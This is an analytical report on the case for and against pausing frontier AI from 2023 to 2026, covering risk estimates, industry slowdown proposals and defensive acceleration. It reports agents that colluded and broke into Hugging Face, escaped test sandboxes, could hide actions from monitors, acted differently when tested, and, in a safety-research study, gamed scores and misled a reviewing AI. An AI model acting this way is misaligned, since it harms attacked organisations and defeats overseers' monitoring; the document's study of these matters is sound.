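| Future people count equally, over a billion years | 0.0000001 points |

The threshold falls when AI is very dangerous, because the people who die waiting would have had only an even chance of being rescued. The figure for diseases is based on each person saved gaining 15 years and the average person losing 40 to extinction. The figure for growth uses Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. It applies at today's American living standards and would shrink as people became richer. If γ is 2, doubling consumption reduces the part due to growth from 1.3 points to 0.6.

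The threshold also varies with age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the coming year, and should welcome a year's delay that cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points. A frail 90-year-old might need a cut of 15 percentage points or more. A government that counted only its current citizens would still have to decide whose risk of dying to use.

Besides these thresholds, the calculation depends on how much safer a year's delay can make AI, which in turn depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. If the risk is 1%, researchers would have to remove almost three-quarters of it in a year to justify the wait. If the risk is 10%, they would have to remove about 7% of it, and if it is 50%, less than 1%. Published estimates of the risk cover this whole range and more, so two people with the same values and the same formula can reach opposite conclusions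 about a pause.

Delay also might not reduce the risk at all. Companies might spend the year building larger data centres, or a less careful rival might take the lead. But a delay that gave researchers time with a nearly finished system might reduce the risk as much as many ordinary years of delay. The calculation therefore depends on what people do with the extra time as well as how much of it they have.

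### The inputs that decide the answer

How much risk is worth accepting depends mostly on four inputs. The largest is whether future people count, a moral question that no measurement will settle and that changes the threshold by a factor of millions. The second largest is how much a year of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured even roughly. OpenAI can report how many weeks its staff spent on safety, but not how much that work reduced the risk.

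The third is the share of deaths that AI would prevent, and how soon. Present systems offer little guidance, since the promising drug rentosertib still faces years of trials. However long trials take, if their length stays the same, delaying AI by a year pushes the resulting cures back by a year. The delay does less harm if existing AI, or medicine without AI, would have found the cure anyway.

The fourth is how people value very long lives and very high incomes. Economists have estimated γ from the ways people work, save and buy insurance, with results from below 1 to well above 2. In Jones's model, one value in that range would justify a one-in-three risk of human extinction, while another would justify no more than a few per cent. The estimates also come from choices between ordinary incomes, so they are weak evidence of how people would value a 55-fold increase.

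About 60 million people die each year, so each year of delay could lose at most that many lives. The death rate is the only input in the example that statisticians know well, and Andreessen is right that it belongs in the debate. To justify a policy of acceleration, he would also have to show that AI could prevent a large share of those deaths, and that hurrying would raise the risk of everyone dying by no more than a fraction of a percentage point.

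## Calls to pause or slow frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

People who want frontier AI to slow down think that hurrying raises the risk of catastrophe by much more than a fraction of a percentage point. They made four main proposals between 2023 and 2026. Campaigners outside the industry asked for a six-month pause and then for a ban on superintelligence. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow down, and in September the head of Anthropic asked his industry to start.

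Advocates of a pause or slowdown base their case on three claims. First, developers are making AI systems more capable faster than anyone is learning to check and control them. Second, a more capable system does more damage when it goes wrong. Third, a company that slows down loses ground to one that doesn't, so the gap between capability and control won't close by itself. If all three are true, speeding up development without speeding up safety work raises the risk of catastrophe, because companies will run more capable systems with less control over them. This conclusion doesn't apply to a government that only speeds up the adoption of existing models, or that speeds up safety research enough to keep pace.

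### Whether control is keeping up

One of the main ways to supervise a reasoning model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it is planning something forbidden. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A model that recognises a test may also behave well only during the test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to notice more often when they are being tested and current auditing methods to degrade further, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

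Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research (a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI), reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they also found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

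There is also evidence that monitoring still works. In September OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that agents could escape and reach the live internet, but had no known route they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI was assessing its own monitors, and the finding applies only to the agents of that autumn.

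Researchers have no measure of control comparable to METR's time horizons for capability, so nobody can plot the two and check whether the gap between them is widening. The claim that it is widening relies on developers' statements and on the flaws that they and others keep finding. The statements deserve some weight, since OpenAI gains little commercially by saying it is getting worse at monitoring its own products.

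### AI that does AI research

The gap could widen quickly if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei gave this as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its successors.

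The companies' figures show that AI does much more of the work than it used to. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce those ratings, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

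AI's share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. AI's help with tasks that people lead would increase the speedup, and waiting for chips to finish experiments would reduce it.

Public measures so far show no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 16 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 15 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. METR did estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast in October as a year earlier, but the estimate has a wide range and covers only one company, some of whose models the public hasn't seen. According to The Free Press Journal,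 OpenAI reports a steep acceleration in its own progress in 2026, which it attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and after one upgrade they began answering long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki worries that research on training methods could see a similar surge as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

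### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Amodei stresses that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

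Other companies' agents had also exceeded their instructions. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The Straits Times reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

These incidents support the claim that more capable models do more damage when they fail. The models of 2023 could not have broken into Hugging Face, however badly their makers had trained them. Amodei accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months, more skilled agents with the same flaws could take over much of the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at this forecast.

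The incidents are weaker evidence that stronger models are more inclined to misbehave. Companies were running far more agents in 2026, and giving them more freedom, so they would have seen more incidents even if each agent had been as reliable as before. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, concedes that the cause may be "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". If he is right, companies could prevent many such incidents with ordinary security work, which takes weeks and doesn't require a long halt. But negligence wouldn't explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack nobody had ordered, and security work wouldn't stop the next model from pursuing a better score by any means.

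### What competition does to caution

In July, Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among American developers that they might soon have to slow down, but that no company could realistically do so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone does better if all hold back than if all press on, but each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. A promise to hold back is therefore hard to trust unless the players can see one another's moves and punish cheating.

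OpenAI's history is some evidence for this. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Both team leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

But OpenAI slowed down alone in 2026, which disproved the strong version of the claim, that no company can. In August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. Late that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised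 scope in internal tests.

These were short pauses by a company in the lead. At its recent pace, Epoch AI's index rises less than half a point in 11 days, and by December Epoch AI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. But Altman and Brockman say the September pause did hurt their company's competitive position, and complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Even a short pause would be harder for a company in fourth place or one about to run out of money.

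### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The two best-known surveys of catastrophic risk are several years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists debated for months with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

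| Who answered | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, because people can't control AI | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
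| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |

The researchers' answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one way AI could cause extinction, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and the wording evidently affected their answers a great deal. Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and nobody knows whether worried people were more likely to reply. Well-known individuals disagree even more. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, while his fellow pioneer Yann LeCun has said less than 0.01%.

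One reason to take the superforecasters seriously is that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. But they underestimated AI's progress. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and in 2022 the superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, while the AI specialists had given it 8.6%.

The spread in risk estimates matters for policy because a year's delay is justified for people alive today only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.73 percentage points. If the whole risk is 0.38%, no delay can do that. If it is 5%, researchers would have to remove about a seventh of it in the year. The surveys didn't ask how much of the risk a slower pace would remove. That question is more useful, and even a perfect estimate of the total wouldn't answer it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as having a fixed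 chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern it.

### The six-month pause and the ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and developers and independent experts were to use it to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

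No major developer paused in response. Musk had already registered a new AI company, xAI, in March, and Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Later that month, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but didn't ask anyone to slow down.

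Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He has a point about experiments, but the signatories mainly wanted time for rules and outside auditors, which do not require a dangerous model to study. Anthropic and OpenAI did not commit to resident outside evaluators until September 2026, three and a half years later.

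In October 2025 the institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", in a statement reproduced by plex (2025) in *Statement on Superintelligence*. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Unlike the institute's earlier demand, this one had no fixed period and did not refer to a particular model.

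SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, and the AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 within weeks. The signatories were politically diverse. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Hinton, Bengio and five Nobel laureates alongside Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The campaigners also published a poll in which only 5% of Americans supported fast, unregulated development. This result needs some caution because the campaigners commissioned the poll, and one question can't show how much people would give up to avoid such development.

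The statement doesn't set a threshold for superintelligence or name a body to decide when scientists have reached consensus. A company training a somewhat better model could therefore sincerely claim to comply. The wording suits a coalition whose members agree on little else, but a legislator would have to add nearly everything needed to make a ban enforceable.

### The industry asks for brakes

The people building the systems made the next appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories at launch, and the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 in early August. They included Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

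The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked for the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to change pace now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He quotes a similar response from OpenAI, which thought the world might need to pace AI at some point. Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories had the regulatory climate in mind. Earlier that year, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Governments could evidently already hold back a finished model, but they had no way to slow the work inside every company at once.

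Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei dropped the conditional and said companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, which he distinguished from halting training. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

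Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Altman as saying that the need to pace the frontier had been a main subject of recent discussions at OpenAI. President Trump rejected a slowdown, although the voluntary White House accord he signed with six companies later that month also favoured outside checks.

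Agreement on limits faces a legal obstacle as well as a political one. Competitors who jointly restrict what they produce may break American antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need the government's support. Alaga and Schuett had already considered the legal question in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which proposed that when one developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer and its competitors should pause related work until they have safeguards in place.

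### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. At its recent pace, the index moves less than two points in six weeks.

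Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Two weeks isn't long to look for flaws, and researchers can use the previous model meanwhile, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he suggests 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop its successor.

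He also proposes that companies assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and that public agencies or licensed outsiders test models and can block their training or release. Of the proposals by company leaders, this comes closest to what a techno-progressive would need, which is a public body that can stop a private project.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can understand and monitor AI better, a plan that Altman backed, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For N tokens (words or pieces of words), the log-perplexity is

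ℓ = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. On OpenAI's test data GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw its models acquire transformative skills in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more such skills between 0.7 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about one half, but doesn't know what they will be.

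Developers can track this measure during training, before anyone knows what a model can do, but comparing companies is harder. David Manheim, posting as Davidmanheim, points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This spreads the same total uncertainty over more tokens, which lowers the average. With 30% more tokens, a model no better than GPT-4 would score 0.91/1.3, or 0.70, and would seem to reach the level that worries Pachocki. Developers could avoid this by dividing total uncertainty by the number of characters and testing every model on the same text.

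Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later and wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. According to Diario TI, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

### Computing power that piles up

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the open-source group EleutherAI, made the best-known case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). One of her objections, which Nick Bostrom shares, is that chips and better methods would accumulate during a pause in training. When training resumed, developers could use them all at once, and capabilities would jump instead of rising in steps that people can study.

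The longer a pause lasts, the more computing power developers could use when it ends. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year. After a six-month pause, developers could use twice as much as before, which is small next to the roughly 70-fold increase between GPT-3 and GPT-4. After a five-year pause, they could use about a thousand times as much. Investors would probably buy fewer chips during a five-year pause, but they wouldn't stop, because companies would still need chips to serve customers.

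A rule for what developers may do after a pause would help more than making the pause shorter. If they may raise capability only one step at a time, as under Pachocki's successive limits, chips stockpiled during the pause don't produce a sudden jump in capability. Better methods are harder to contain, since researchers can develop them in small experiments that a ban on large training runs wouldn't cover.

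### Rivals who keep going

Belrose also argued that research would move to countries with weaker rules. Amodei partly agrees, calling stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants to slow down only as far as America's lead allows, and to protect that lead with export controls. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Chinese critics call this a Cold War tactic.

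He wants to use the lead to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. In July 2026 the best Chinese model was four or five months behind. That is enough time for Anthropic's six-week delay or a single wait of 60 to 90 days. It isn't enough for an extra year unless China also slows down, either by agreement or because it lacks chips.

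Mowshowitz thinks the Chinese threat is smaller, because a lab that follows closely may not be able to advance the frontier on its own. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, suggest that he wouldn't. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the safety claim without arguing for it.

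### Checking compliance

An agreement to slow down depends on the parties' ability to detect cheating, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" conceded that the world lacks the tools to do this. A frontier training run would be hard to hide, because it needs so many chips and so much electricity that satellites, power companies and chip sellers can all provide evidence of it. A company using a finished model to improve the next one is much harder to detect, because from outside, the data centre looks as if it is serving customers.

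Resident evaluators are meant to fill that gap. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI suggests that outsiders can find flaws the company has missed. But Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories haven't given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also expects that a reluctant company could game its own risk reports. Evaluators in the United States or China also can't reassure the other country's government, so the method is much further along for American companies than for the international agreement that a long slowdown would need.

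### Safety research that needs strong models

Belrose's remaining objection is that safety researchers learn by working with the most capable systems, so a pause would leave them with only theory. Much of the record supports her. In 2023, for example, researchers could not have studied hundreds of agents conspiring to attack a real company, because no such agents existed.

Amodei accepts the premise but draws the opposite conclusion for 2026. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. If researchers have years of work to do on these models, they don't need a stronger one yet. The objection is then about when to slow down, and it is much stronger against stopping at GPT-4 than against stopping at a model that can already break out of its test environment. It also applies to any pause that denies safety researchers access to the best existing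 models, but none of the four proposals would do that.

Nobody can say how long studying current AI systems will keep producing useful findings, because some dangers may appear only in stronger systems, as skills in mathematics and hacking did. Slowing down in steps, with a period of study at each new level of capability, addresses this problem better than a single long halt.

### Whose interests the alarm serves

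Marc Andreessen's suspicion that companies exploit fear to shut out competitors was easier to believe in 2026, when the companies themselves were warning about AI. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, asked whether the September call was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Others thought it was marketing for Anthropic's coming share sale. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, and Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later.

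A leading company benefits if everyone stops where they are. The details of a rule can also favour one company over another. For example, under a limit on perplexity per token, a measure OpenAI proposed, Anthropic would have to stop at a lower level of real ability than OpenAI. Such an advantage could be worth a great deal of money even if nobody intended it.

But the wish to keep competitors out doesn't explain the whole movement. Bengio and Hinton, who have no frontier company to protect, asked for a ban on superintelligence, and campaigners were calling for a pause long before the industry joined them. Amodei also proposes letting regulators block his own company's models, and opposes a federal law that would prevent states from going further. If the leaders merely wanted to keep others out, they could have asked for a licence whose requirements they already met.

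Anthropic's sincerity will be easiest to judge in January, when it has to decide whether its next model is ready to train. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security, and every extra week would now cost his new shareholders money.

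## Defensive acceleration

A government worried about dangerous AI can slow its development or speed up protections against it. Supporters of defensive acceleration (d/acc) prefer to speed up protections where possible. They agree with accelerationists that delaying technology usually leads to deaths, and with safety campaigners that a few technologies could kill everyone. They want to change the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones.

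### Bostrom's principle

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed that societies hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered it as an alternative to slowing all technology.

Because the principle only requires a change in timing, steering can help even if people will eventually build anything that is feasible, a worry that *Differential technological development* raises. Suppose a weapon is due in 2035 and the defence against it in 2040, and each unprotected year carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The five-year gap adds up to a risk of about 5%. Bringing the defence forward by three years and delaying the weapon by two would remove that risk, even though both technologies still arrive.

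The idea has precedents. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, cites the Mohists of ancient China, who taught cities how to withstand sieges in order to make wars of conquest impractical. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, cite low-emission energy, which governments promoted because it reduces the harm from fossil fuels. They suggest that governments apply the same reasoning when funding biology and AI research.

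### Buterin's version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the principle into a broader political philosophy. He published *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after Marc Andreessen's manifesto, and Fortune (2023) described it as a response. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology and thinks American regulators approve drugs too slowly. But he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit alone to produce the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after governments and companies paid for decades of research.

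Buterin's argument depends on how hard it is to do harm compared with how hard it is to prevent it. Where research can make defence easier than attack, he wants to fund the defence first. This saves lives directly, and he thinks it also protects freedom. The police have less reason to monitor everyone in search of hackers if computers are secure, and governments have less reason to confine people to their homes if vaccines arrive quickly.

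His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped a decentralised democracy survive among stronger neighbours. This is weak evidence, since the Netherlands and Denmark are flat and democratic, while Afghanistan is mountainous and has rarely been free. The claim about surveillance and lockdowns is more convincing because it doesn't depend on geography.

In *d/acc* (2025), his review a year later, Buterin explains why he wants acceleration, defence and decentralisation together. Without defence, decentralised acceleration is a version of effective accelerationism and leaves people exposed to catastrophe or to a strongman who offers protection. Defence under central control can lead to mass surveillance, and the central authority may itself cause the disaster. Without acceleration, whoever keeps developing technology in secret gets ahead.

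Buterin divides defence into four areas.

| Area | Threats | Defences he favours |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, rapid tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking, theft and spam | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, proof of citizenship that doesn't reveal a person's name |
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Local supplies of essentials, solar power and batteries, satellite internet |
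| Information | Scams and false claims | Fact-checks that people of opposing politics approve, prediction markets |

The information area is the hardest, because people often disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin admits some of the tools he includes in this area help people reach agreement and don't really defend anyone. He has done the most in biology, where he helped set up a fund called Balvi with money from an unexpected cryptocurrency windfall in 2021.

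### Clean air before an engineered plague

Air filtration is a good test of the proposal. A vaccine has to match the virus, so an attacker could use AI to design a virus that evades existing vaccines. A filter would still remove the airborne particles carrying that virus, however it was designed.

A standard model, the Wells–Riley equation, gives the chance of catching an airborne disease in a shared room as

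P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q),

where I is the number of infectious people, q the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, p how fast people breathe, t the time they spend there and Q the supply of clean air. Suppose the exponent is −0.3 for a day in an ordinary office, which makes the chance of infection 26%. Tripling the clean air changes the exponent to −0.1 and lowers the chance to 9.5%, a cut of 63%.

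Suppose each infected person infects three others, 60% of infections happen in schools, offices and other buildings where the government has installed filters, and the filters prevent 63% of the infections there. The average falls from 3 to 3 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.63), or about 1.87. If each round of infection takes five days, then 50 days after a single case, the tenth round produces about 59,000 new cases without filters and about 500 with them.

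The outbreak is still growing, so people also need to detect it. Masks and isolation would have to prevent 67% of infections to stop it without filters, but only 47% with them. Monitoring sewage for unfamiliar pathogens would let people start these measures sooner. Without filters, a warning two rounds of infection earlier would mean a ninth as many new cases per round when the response began.

Cleaning the air may work less well in real buildings than the equation predicts. In a trial in Australian care homes, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, residents whose air purifiers had working filters had fewer respiratory infections, but the difference could have been due to chance. An attacker could also choose a disease that spreads by touch, food or water.

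There is a strong case for spending public money on air filters, because a landlord who installs them pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people the tenants would have infected elsewhere. Refitting a country's schools and offices would take years, so a government would have to begin before it knew when AI would make biological attacks easier. If no attack came, people would still breathe less smoke and probably catch fewer colds. The programme also does not require slowing AI or getting a rival country's agreement.

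### Liability and a brake on computing power

Safety researchers objected to Buterin's first essay, *My techno-optimism*, arguing that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, too soon for most defences to be ready. The essay had no specific plan for slowing AI down, but his 2025 review has two.

The first is legal liability for the damage AI does. Buterin would start with users, because they decide what a model does and would then demand tools that obey them. Since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, he would also consider holding liable the companies that run models and those that train them. He suggests making owners pay, too, when an AI takes over their equipment to cause a catastrophe. Under this rule, if OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's servers to cause a catastrophe in July 2026, Hugging Face would have had to pay part of the damages. This is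 harsh on the victim of a break-in, but it would give every data centre and laboratory a reason to improve its security.

Liability works less well for the largest harms. A company can lose only what it owns, so damages beyond that add nothing to its incentive to be careful, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Buterin adds that militaries, which he thinks are the most likely to cause an AI disaster, would escape liability.

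His second plan, in case liability isn't enough, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that shut them down unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would serve every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt an army or a favoured company.

If the computing power for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a 90% cut would set it back about 1.7 years (ln 10/ln 4), and a 99% cut 3.3 years. AI itself would be set back less, because developers would keep their better methods. Manufacturers would have to install the component years before anyone needed it. The proposal would also centralise a great deal of power, although its proponent advocates decentralisation, because any one of the three bodies could switch off most of the world's AI.

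In March 2026, Buterin still preferred this idea to Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt data centres (Basu, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*). He sees both plans as temporary. He expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now, so the defences have to be ready by then.

### Whether AI can speed up safety research

The most direct defence against dangerous AI is research on how to control it, but speeding up this research helps only if it catches up with capabilities research. Suppose that at today's pace researchers need *S* years to learn how to control a dangerous system, and developers need *C* years to build one. If safety research speeds up by a factor of *a* and capabilities research by a factor of *b*, safety research finishes first only if *S/a* < *C/b*. If *S* is ten years and *C* is five, safety research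 has to speed up more than twice as much as capabilities research. If AI doubled the speed of both, developers would build the dangerous system in two and a half years, but researchers would need five to learn how to control it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much safety work AI agents can do by themselves. The study came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to misbehave less. The failures included lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false belief, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

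Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It shared the result with the other agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and hid the test questions from the agents.

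For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not been optimising for. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour rather than merely learning to pass particular tests.

The comparison with people is much weaker. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method, and they could not test and revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, but it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of its lead must be luck, since the highest of 150 noisy scores is usually higher than the method's true performance. The researchers would also have done better if they had been allowed to run experiments, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Still,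 an agent cost far less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. Another AI found these cases afterwards, so an agent that hid its cheating better might have escaped notice.

In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well it did.

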